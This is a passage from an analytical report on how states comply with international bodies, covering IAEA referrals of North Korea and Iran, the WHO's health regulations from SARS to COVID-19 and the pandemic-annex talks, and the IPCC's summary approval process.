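The Board has reported several states to the Council under these rules. The five best-known cases ended very differently.

| State and year reported | What the Agency reported | What the Security Council did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret enrichment programme | Had already ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War, and kept broad sanctions in place | Inspectors dismantled the programme in the 1990s |
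| North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | Undeclared plutonium, then the expulsion of inspectors | Asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT in 1993, did nothing in 2003, and imposed sanctions after a nuclear test in 2006 | Left the NPT and built nuclear weapons |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret enrichment programme that Libya had already admitted | Welcomed its decision to disarm | Gave up the programme |
| Syria, 2011 | A building, bombed by Israel in 2007, that was very likely an undeclared reactor | Took no action | Unresolved when the Assad government fell in December 2024 |
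| Iran, 2006 and 2026 | Hidden nuclear work, later unexplained uranium and loss of access | Imposed sanctions from 2006 to 2010, and none after the 2026 report | Unresolved |

Iraq and Libya disarmed, but their cases are poor evidence that a referral to the Security Council makes states comply. Iraq had just lost a war, and the ceasefire gave inspectors far more authority than an ordinary safeguards agreement would have. Libya had negotiated its disarmament with the United States and Britain before the Board voted, and the Board reported it to the Council for information only, praising its cooperation. By contrast, North Korea, Syria and Iran refused to comply, and the Agency's findings did not settle any of their cases.

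### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested several batches over several years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the Agency demanded access to them. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT.

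Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under the standard agreement, safeguards last only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. A state caught cheating can therefore end both its promise and the Agency's right to check it by withdrawing.

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council passed Resolution 825, with China abstaining, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

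A year later, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of past plutonium production. The Board suspended technical assistance, one of the few penalties it controls, but the assistance was worth too little to change North Korea's mind. North Korea responded within days by resigning from the IAEA.

The United States had more to offer. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant. In return it was to get two modern power reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the freeze, which held for eight years. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a separate, secret programme to enrich uranium, which North Korea denied. The oil shipments stopped, and in December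 North Korea broke the Agency's seals and expelled the inspectors.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. NPT members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and their later conferences have avoided ruling on it. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but the Council took no action when it met in April. It imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea had carried out six tests by 2017.

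The inspectors did well to catch a false declaration within months, from traces of material, in a country that was trying to mislead them. In terms of the earlier formula, the chance of detection was high, but neither the Agency nor, for a long time, the Council backed detection with a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of a bomb. The eight-year freeze came from a deal over oil and reactors, and the IAEA's role was to verify the freeze.

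### Iran's first referral and the 2015 deal

Iran has been through the Article XII.C procedure twice. Dissidents exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002, and inspectors then found that the country had concealed nuclear work for years. In February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran kept enriching, the Council imposed sanctions in several rounds up to 2010, and the United States and the European Union later added tight restrictions on Iranian oil and banks.

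*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to accept extensive inspection, and the other parties agreed to lift nuclear sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the earlier sanctions resolutions would end only when the Council received an IAEA report on Iran's first steps, so for once the Agency's reporting had a direct material effect.

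The negotiators also found a way around the veto. Under a procedure diplomats call *snapback*, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the nuclear limits. The Agency could certify Iran's compliance but had no power to keep sanctions lifted. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified.

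Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025. According to the IAEA Board's resolution of 20 November 2025, six Security Council resolutions have applied again since 28 September. Iran, Russia and China reject this and treat those resolutions as terminated. Because the snapback required no vote to restore the sanctions, Russia and China could not use their vetoes as permanent members to stop it, but they can still refuse to recognise the sanctions.

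### The finding of June 2025 and the loss of access

The Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time on 12 June 2025, in the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). The Jerusalem Post also dates the finding to June 2025, but *Arms Control Today* incorrectly dates it to June 2026. On 10 June 2026, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board only recalled the 2025 finding and regretted that Iran had not remedied the breach.

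The finding concerned man-made uranium particles at sites that Iran had never declared. It came before Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, so it cannot be about access to bombed buildings. The Director General had concluded that three of the undeclared sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. At one undeclared site, Turquzabad, Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment until 2018 and then moved it to an unknown place. The Board also accused Iran of cleaning up sites and giving false explanations, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

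The United States joined the Israeli attack, and twelve days of strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran then passed a law restricting cooperation with the IAEA. The Board took up the issue three more times.

| Date of resolution | For / against / abstaining | What the Board did | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 / 3 / 11 | Found non-compliance | Announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges |
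| 20 November 2025 | 19 / 3 / 12 | Demanded information on uranium stocks and access to verify it | Cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 / 3 / 10 | Recalled the finding and repeated its demands | Gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility before the September report |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 / 3 / 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Rejected the report as political and unlawful |

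The cancelled agreement was a real loss. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, had signed it with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo in September 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*), and by November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the November vote prompted Iran to cancel. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader.

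Votes for the resolutions rose from 19 to 23 while inspectors' access shrank. Some of the increase may come from changes in the Board's membership, and the wars make it impossible to blame the resolutions alone for the lost access. But the record gives little reason to think a larger majority would bring the inspectors back. Waiting did not work either. The Western governments that sponsored the September resolution argued that Iran had used none of the time each delay gave it to change course.

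### The second referral

Russia, China and Niger voted against the September resolution. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the Board asked Grossi to send its findings and the latest report on Iran to the Security Council, and it imposed no sanctions. Iran's foreign ministry pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. In a joint statement quoted by *Arms Control Today*, Russia, China and Iran said the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter.

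The Security Council took up the report on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, which he called its legal obligation. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. In 2006 both had voted to report Iran and then for sanctions. The Agency's procedure had not changed since then, but its effect depended on whether the permanent members agreed.

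### Did the attacks make inspection impossible?

Iran argues that it cannot do what the Board demands. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the Agency, told the Board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible" and noted that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He relied on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allow a state to suspend a duty when unforeseen events make it impossible or radically change the circumstances. He argued that the attackers should answer for the consequences, and added that the Agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material in Iran.

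France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States replied in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that safeguards cannot be suspended under any circumstances. They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but the Agency had said repeatedly that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept its inspectors out and that they could return at short notice.

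Neither side fully answers the other. Inspectors can check for radiation or unstable buildings, but those checks cannot show whether aircraft will return, and one of the four governments giving the assurance was bombing Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in the week of the September vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Yet inspectors worked at Bushehr days later, from 12 to 15 September, so the fighting did not make every visit impossible.

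Physical danger also does not explain why Iran has withheld information, since it could report how much uranium survived without letting anyone into a damaged tunnel. Its concern about confidentiality is a better argument. In a letter to the Agency, Iran objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for guarantees that nobody would disclose or misuse what it told inspectors. A government that expects more air strikes has reason to fear that its declarations will be used to choose targets. This is a serious problem for any inspection system, because safeguards depend on states being able to report honestly without endangering themselves.

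None of this answers the original finding, because the Agency had been investigating the unexplained uranium particles since 2019, long before the attacks. Najafi replied that the Board closed its file on Iran's past activities in 2015 and that the Agency has not proved any diversion. The Board has the stronger legal case on this point, because its complaint concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over evidence that came later, and the standard agreement lets the Board report a state when the Agency cannot verify what happened.

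The dispute was no closer to being resolved by the next Board meeting. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a report of 13 November in which the Agency called its lack of information a "proliferation concern". The Agency still could not check Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it should normally verify every month. It did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held any nuclear material. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the June 2025 strikes began.

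The Board met the following week. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the past quarter. Najafi answered that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Unlike North Korea, Iran has stayed in the NPT. It told the Agency that it would resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed, and that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the United States was threatening to attack.

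## Why do states follow the WHO in some emergencies and ignore it in others?

The WHO's regulations bind every member that does not opt out, under Articles 21 and 22 of the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946). Article 21 limits the regulations to five technical subjects, including quarantine, the naming of diseases and the safety of medicines in international trade. Article 22 also lets a member accept a regulation with reservations.

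For anything else, the World Health Assembly needs a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote. *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control* (Fidler, 2003) treats both treaties and regulations as resting on consent, but a government's silence counts as consent only to a regulation.

The WHO has used this power mainly to adopt the International Health Regulations, which are meant to stop disease from crossing borders without disrupting travel and trade more than necessary. The current version dates from 2005, and the Assembly has amended it three times.

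### What the Regulations require

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the latest text. The table shows how the main articles apply as an outbreak develops.

| Step | What the state has to do | What happens if it does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 6) | Report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it | The WHO can use other sources, but has to ask the state to confirm them |
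| Verification (Article 10) | Reply to the WHO within 24 hours with whatever information it has | If the state also declines help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other states what it knows |
| Declaration of an emergency (Article 12) | Discuss the event with the Director-General | The Director-General can declare an emergency anyway |
| Temporary recommendations (Article 15) | Nothing, because these are "non-binding advice" | Nothing |
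| Restrictions beyond WHO advice (Article 43) | Keep them no stricter than necessary, and explain serious disruption to travel or trade within 48 hours | The WHO can ask the state to think again |
| Disputes (Article 56) | Negotiate with the other state | Arbitration follows only if both states have accepted it |

A government can put off its deadline for notifying the WHO by putting off its assessment of the event, because the 24 hours begin with that assessment, not when the first patient falls ill. Officials use a chart with four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? The state must notify if at least two answers are yes. A government that delays can argue later that the early evidence was too thin to answer yes.

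Confidentiality rules generally stop the WHO from passing the details of a notification to all other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally, or found that local control is likely to fail. Even then, it can inform the public only if other information about the event is already circulating and people need an authoritative account. As with the IAEA, these limits make it safer for governments to report honestly, but they also make it harder for the WHO to shame those that do not.

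The Director-General has more freedom over the declaration itself. A committee of outside experts gives advice, and the affected state can present its case, but if the state and the Director-General don't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can decide without the state's consent. At the IAEA, by contrast, only the Board can make a finding against a state, not the Director General.

Article 43 then gives states much of their freedom back. A government may go further than the WHO recommends if its measures give at least as much protection and less restrictive ones would not be enough. It must base them on scientific evidence or, where that is insufficient, on the available information, and review them within three months. In a new epidemic the evidence is nearly always insufficient at first, so a government can usually find some basis for closing a border.

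#### Pressure without penalties

The Regulations do not provide for fines, suspension or sanctions against a state that breaks them. Villarreal (2022) describes arbitration as the last step, available only after mediation and similar efforts have failed. A dispute with the WHO itself goes to the Health Assembly, where the accused state's fellow members sit.

The Assembly can suspend a member's vote and services for unpaid dues or in "other exceptional circumstances". These might include a serious breach of the Regulations, but withdrawing health services from a country with an epidemic would put its neighbours in more danger.

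Other governments can also press a state over restrictions that go beyond WHO advice. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, China quarantined travellers from Mexico, and the WHO asked it to justify this. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010) reports that Mexico called the measures unjustified, threatened to retaliate and sent an aeroplane to Shanghai to bring its citizens home.

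### SARS and the travel warnings of 2003

In 2003 the WHO had far less legal power than it has now. The Regulations then in force covered only a short list of diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO could issue recommendations only after a state had reported an outbreak. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and dangerous pneumonia, was not on the list.

The first known case of SARS occurred in Guangdong, a province in southern China, in November 2002. The provincial government told Beijing about the outbreak on 8 February 2003, and on 14 February the health ministry told the WHO that the disease was under control. A week later an infected traveller from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and SARS began to spread around the world.

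The WHO had already heard about the outbreak from unofficial sources. It issued a global alert on 12 March, and on 2 April it advised against unnecessary travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong without asking China's permission. It also publicly criticised the Chinese government for suppressing information, although it had not normally criticised members in public (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen 2014, *WHO decides on the exception?*). Neither the Regulations nor the Constitution expressly allowed it to issue global alerts, and Fidler considers its authority to do so unclear.

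China changed its position in stages within three weeks. Guangdong let a WHO team in on 3 April, the day after the travel warning, but the health minister was still calling China "safe" that day. On 8 April a retired surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told *Time* magazine that officials were under-reporting cases in Beijing. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and announced nine times as many confirmed cases as the day before.

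*Plagues, Public Health, and Politics* concludes that China acknowledged the problem and accepted help only under political pressure from the rest of the world. The dates support this for access to Guangdong, but less clearly for the honest figures, which came only after a Chinese doctor, Jiang Yanyong, had exposed the false ones. China also had new leaders, who could blame officials they had inherited. Outside pressure probably made concealment more damaging to China, and Jiang's disclosure made it much harder to continue.

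Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that SARS cost China $6.1 billion, or 0.5 per cent of its national income, in 2003. Nobody can say how much of that the WHO caused, because many travellers would have avoided a deadly epidemic without official advice. But the WHO could lift its travel warning, which gave it something to offer a government that wanted visitors back.

On 23 April, for example, the WHO warned travellers against visiting Toronto, and Canada protested. The WHO lifted the warning a week later. Its criteria were fewer than 60 current cases, no more than five new ones a day, 20 days without infection in the wider community, and no newly exported cases. Canadian authorities also promised to screen passengers at airports, as the WHO had recommended. According to Fidler, Canada challenged the advice about Toronto but never the WHO's right to give such advice.

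Canada's airport screening for SARS is a good example of a state complying with the WHO to little effect. *Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005), a study for Canada's public health agency, concluded that screening at borders may not help to control the disease. Canada did what the WHO wanted, and this may have helped its reputation more than anyone's health.

#### How far members would go afterwards

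The WHO announced on 5 July 2003 that SARS was under control worldwide, and its members treated the episode as a success. In May they had passed a resolution asking the Director-General to alert the world to serious threats, even those in their own countries, but it did not let the WHO send in teams without a government's permission. Fidler shows that newspapers were wrong to report that the WHO had gained new powers to carry out inspections. The WHO's staff had proposed that it could send a team "after informing the government concerned", but the Assembly adopted wording that requires collaboration with national authorities.

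The 2005 Regulations turned much of the WHO's improvised response into law. They required states to report any event that might become an international emergency, rather than only diseases on a list, and they let the WHO use unofficial reports.

China changed too. In 2004 it set up an online system that let local hospitals report suspected cases of 37 diseases directly to national authorities, according to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*. Its public health spending almost doubled between 2002 and 2006. Chan and colleagues, who spoke to three senior health officials in Beijing, attribute China's greater cooperation with international institutions partly to its "loss of face" and partly to a wish to look like a responsible state. Officials have an obvious reason to describe their government this way, but the spending suggests that China did more than try to improve its image.

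### Swine flu and the cost of being believed

The WHO used its new emergency powers for the first time on 25 April 2009, over a strain of influenza that had spread from Mexico. On 11 June it declared a pandemic. This time rich countries largely followed its advice to order vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Some governments had little choice but to follow the WHO. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 22 European governments had signed advance contracts with drug companies to buy vaccines if a pandemic was declared. The WHO's declaration directly triggered 11 of these contracts, and the governments had to buy large stocks that they never used. The WHO had no power to make them buy vaccines, but the drug companies could enforce the contracts.

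The disease turned out to be fairly mild, and governments began to ask how the WHO had reached its decision. It had removed severity from its published definition of a pandemic a few weeks before declaring one. It had also kept secret the names of its expert advisers, several of whom had close ties to companies that profited from the orders. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of legislators from European countries, held an inquiry and severely criticised the WHO.

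This leads Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen to worry that emergency powers tempt the WHO to declare further emergencies, with few of the checks that a national government would face, whereas many scholars worry that the WHO is too weak. They suggest, among other things, letting one body declare the emergency and another choose the response. Repeated declarations could also weaken the WHO's authority, because governments that regret following its advice have less reason to follow it next time.

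### COVID-19

The hardest test of the 2005 Regulations began in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice on the city health commission's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January 2020 and received details on 3 January, after the Regulations' 24-hour deadline for a reply.

China maintains that it informed the WHO promptly. Its critics argue that officials knew enough to notify the WHO before it asked, and that they were slow to share evidence that the virus spread between people. The wording of the Regulations makes this difficult to settle, because much depends on when officials assessed the event and what they knew at the time. No state took China to arbitration over it. A breach harms a state's reputation less when observers cannot agree that it happened.

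#### Borders close against advice

On 30 January 2020 the Director-General declared an international emergency and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Other governments introduced their own restrictions, and by spring closed borders were normal in much of the world.

Canada at first followed the WHO's advice and kept its borders open. *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*, an analysis of media coverage, quotes the country's Chief Public Health Officer as saying that Canada had signed the International Health Regulations and that "we'll be called to account if we do anything different". But the advice was not binding, and the WHO could only have asked for an explanation. The case shows that moral authority can restrain a government even with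 little legal force behind it, though the federal government also worried that closing borders would encourage protectionism.

Some provincial premiers argued that the delay was spreading the virus, and provinces brought in their own restrictions. In mid-March the federal government closed the border to most foreign travellers.

Not every such closure is a breach. *Clarifying IHR Article 43* (2020) explains that the Regulations permit countries to exercise their sovereignty by taking additional health measures. Counting travel bans would therefore show how many governments departed from the WHO's advice, but not how many broke the law. To find the breaches, one would have to check whether a milder measure would have worked in each case, what evidence the government had, and whether it sent the WHO its reasons in time.

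### Why the responses differed

The WHO could not penalise states during SARS in 2003 or COVID-19 in 2020, so a lack of penalties cannot explain why states followed its travel advice in the first epidemic but not the second. In 2003 it told travellers to avoid dangerous places. This matched their fears, so most were glad to comply, and the loss of visitors put pressure on the affected governments. In 2020 it asked governments to keep accepting visitors who might be infected, which went against people's fears.

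As a result, a WHO warning in 2003 could drive visitors away from a city, and a government could get the warning lifted by meeting published criteria. In 2020, a government that closed its border lost trade and tourism through its own decision, and the WHO could not add to the loss. In terms of the earlier formula, ignoring the WHO then offered a large gain (*g*) with almost no extra loss (*L*).

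Domestic politics mattered in both cases, and a WHO warning has more effect when someone inside the country can use it. Canada's premiers answered to voters who could see the virus approaching, while the benefits of open borders went partly to other countries. In China in 2003, Jiang's disclosure gave the central government a reason to remove officials who had hidden cases.

Scientific uncertainty is a weaker explanation, because it has had opposite effects in different emergencies. In January 2020 nobody knew how far COVID-19 would spread, and Article 43 lets governments act on incomplete information, so uncertainty made it easier to depart from the WHO's advice. In 2009 European governments knew little about the new influenza, and most reported that the WHO's alert had been critical to their decision to buy vaccines. Uncertainty seems to make governments cautious, and they follow the WHO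 when it recommends the more cautious course.

The scale of the outbreak also made a difference. SARS reached about 32 countries and killed fewer than a thousand people, so a warning about Toronto or Guangdong singled out a particular place. COVID-19 soon affected nearly every country. Shaming a government for closing its border had little force because most other governments had done the same.

These explanations overlap, and two or three epidemics are too few to measure the effect of each one separately. The differences in what the WHO asked for seem most important, because they also explain the response to swine flu.

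Benvenisti (2020) accepts that the WHO reacted slowly to COVID-19 and gave imprudent advice about travel bans, but calls the criticism of it "fundamentally misguided". He argues that protecting global health requires intrusive powers over states that the WHO does not have. This is persuasive about the start of an outbreak, when a right to enter Wuhan might have produced better information, but less so about border closures. Inspectors cannot keep borders open, and it is hard to imagine a penalty that would have made a frightened government admit travellers it wanted to keep out.

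### The amended Regulations

In June 2024 the Health Assembly agreed on amendments in response to COVID-19. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the United States, which was already leaving the WHO, did so. The amendments took effect for most members on 19 September 2025. Four states that had rejected an earlier set had a later timetable, which ran until September 2026.

The amendments add a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*. This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely or likely to, overwhelms health systems or threatens to, and requires a coordinated response from whole governments. It triggers no automatic restrictions. Each state must also name an authority to coordinate how the Regulations are carried out at home. Previously, it needed only a contact point for communicating with the WHO.

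Much of the rest concerns help, including a new financial mechanism to find money for poorer countries' laboratories and surveillance. The Director-General must work to remove barriers to getting vaccines and drugs in an emergency, and states undertake to help "subject to applicable law and available resources". A new committee of all the parties is to oversee implementation in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way.

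These changes fit the managerial school's view that states often break rules because they lack the means to follow them. A country that cannot test for a virus cannot report it, so money for laboratories should improve notification. The money will do less where a government has good laboratories but wants to hide their results. Under the amended text, the WHO "should" share information about a large risk when a state refuses its help, whereas the older text only allowed it to. This makes a government that conceals an outbreak slightly more likely to be exposed, but it adds no penalty.

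### Trading samples for vaccines

The Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is a treaty, not a regulation, so it will bind only the states that accept it. It also lacks an important annex on *pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, which would set out how countries share dangerous viruses and bacteria and what they get in return.

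Companies need samples of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. Poorer countries may supply samples that richer ones need, then find that the richer ones have bought the products first. Under the annex, a company that used the shared material would owe something in return.

Article 12 of the Agreement already specifies how much manufacturers would give in return. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its relevant vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.

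#### The dispute over contracts

These shares apply only to companies that take part, so their effect depends on what obliges a company to sign and when. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, proposed standard contracts that would impose enforceable duties on users as soon as they got access to a pathogen. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected that these duties would fall on researchers long before anyone had a product to sell. They feared that small companies would struggle to meet them and that others would find ways around the system.

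*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two designs that negotiators discussed in July 2026. In the Africa Group's *federated model*, countries or regional centres would keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with them and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using the information. The EU's *hybrid model* would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different routes for different users. Both include binding contracts, a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and identifiers for tracing a sample and its sequence to their origin.

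The disagreement is partly about trust. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Many of the group's members expect companies to have little reason to pay for the data once they are freely available. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke when talks resumed in September demanded contracts.

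#### Do samples give poorer countries leverage?

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) doubts that control over samples gives reliable leverage. A virus that causes a pandemic soon reaches many countries, and a company can get it from a country that asks for nothing in return. It is also hard to prove which sequence a company used. Love would instead attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the finished product, because a manufacturer cannot avoid the government that licenses its vaccine.

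Pakistan responded to this argument at the November talks by saying that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having quick, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they will get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Early samples have some value in a bargain because speed matters a great deal at the start of a pandemic. But that value falls as the virus spreads, and demand for vaccines peaks later.

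Love's alternative would probably be harder for a company to escape, but it would shift leverage to governments with large markets and strong regulators, which have the most power over manufacturers. Many of them are the same rich countries that bought the first vaccines for themselves, and they would have to use that power for the benefit of others. Control over samples is weaker, but poorer countries can use it without anyone's permission.

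#### Where the annex stands

The Health Assembly had hoped to adopt the annex in May 2026, but on 22 May it extended the talks by a year and told negotiators to produce binding contracts as well. The September round dealt with basic questions such as which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories should belong to it. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates saw their positions moving closer but reached no consensus.

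Another round of talks ran from 2 to 13 November, with the same result. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), members promised to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027. As of December 2026 they have not agreed on it, and the Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until they do. Once it opens, 60 states must ratify it before it takes effect. Contracts between the WHO and individual companies might then bind a manufacturer whose government had stayed outside the Agreement, if the company wanted early access to samples badly enough to sign.

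## What does the IPCC change if it cannot tell governments what to do?

In 2020 the WHO could advise governments to keep their borders open. By contrast, the IPCC's rules require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", so they describe the likely results of different choices without recommending one. They can have an effect only through people who use their findings, such as negotiators, judges and ministers.

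### How an assessment is made

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. In each cycle, Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III covers *mitigation*, meaning ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings. Each working group report goes through four stages.

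1. **Scoping.** Experts draft an outline, and governments agree on it.
2. **Author selection.** Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists. The IPCC's Bureau, a group elected by the member governments, chooses among them. The authors work unpaid.
3. **Review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second. The authors have to respond to every comment, and separate review editors check that they do.
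4. **Approval.** The authors condense the report into a Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then go through it line by line, with the authors present, until nobody objects.

The summary is a tiny part of the assessment. More than 830 authors from over 80 countries wrote the fifth assessment, finished in 2014, and over 2,000 experts reviewed it. The authors drew on more than 30,000 papers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2014), which reports from inside the meetings. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole and do not edit them.

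Government approval gives the summary a standing that a scientific academy's report would lack. The Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), a Quaker body that attends as an observer, says this approval establishes "a line of accountability". If a minister calls a finding alarmist, opponents can ask why the same government's delegates agreed to it.

The IPCC's influence has limits. When governments approved the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, the United States said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, at the UN climate summit in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, so it welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead. The United States has since announced that it is leaving the IPCC.

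Approval also makes it hard for the authors to keep an accurate sentence that a government refuses to accept, although they can reject wording that misstates the science. The rules allow the Panel to record a dissent and move on, but delegates usually keep bargaining until everyone agrees. At the IAEA, by contrast, a majority of the Board can outvote the state it is criticising.

### The charts removed in Berlin

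Working Group III met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve its summary. The draft contained charts showing how emissions had changed in each of the World Bank's country income groups. Emissions had risen fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which includes China.

Several developing countries objected to charts in the summary that showed emissions by income. The 1992 climate convention gives developed countries heavier duties than all other countries. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the charts might have suggested a new way to divide those duties. The delegates removed the charts from the summary but left them in the full report and its technical summary, which far fewer people read.

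Within weeks, Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, published a letter of complaint about a different part of the same summary. Delegates had cut almost 75 per cent of the text on international cooperation, because they could all accept only wording that made no government uncomfortable. Stavins suggested renaming the document the "Summary *by* Policymakers". John Broome, a philosopher and fellow author, described in the *London Review of Books* how delegates bargained over a few sentences on ethics.

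Other authors disagreed about what the removal of the charts meant. In *Science* that July, David Victor and two colleagues treated it as a loss of important information and argued that researchers should study better ways to group countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied in the same issue that no way of grouping countries is neutral. A chart of recent emissions growth by income group draws attention to China, while a chart of all emissions since 1850 draws it to Europe and North America. On this view, the delegates had noticed a political choice that the authors had made unintentionally.

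Both points seem right, but the second supports showing several charts, and the delegates showed none. The equivalent summary in 2022 did include a chart of emissions by region, with each region's share of the total since 1850.

#### Does consensus make the findings too cautious?

Critics often say that a text everyone can accept will understate the danger. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". The 2007 assessment, for example, projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because its scientists thought the research was too immature. The next assessment included some of that acceleration and projected 26 to 82 centimetres over a similar period. This caution came from the scientists' own standards of proof rather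 than from governments, so a panel without governments might well have done the same.

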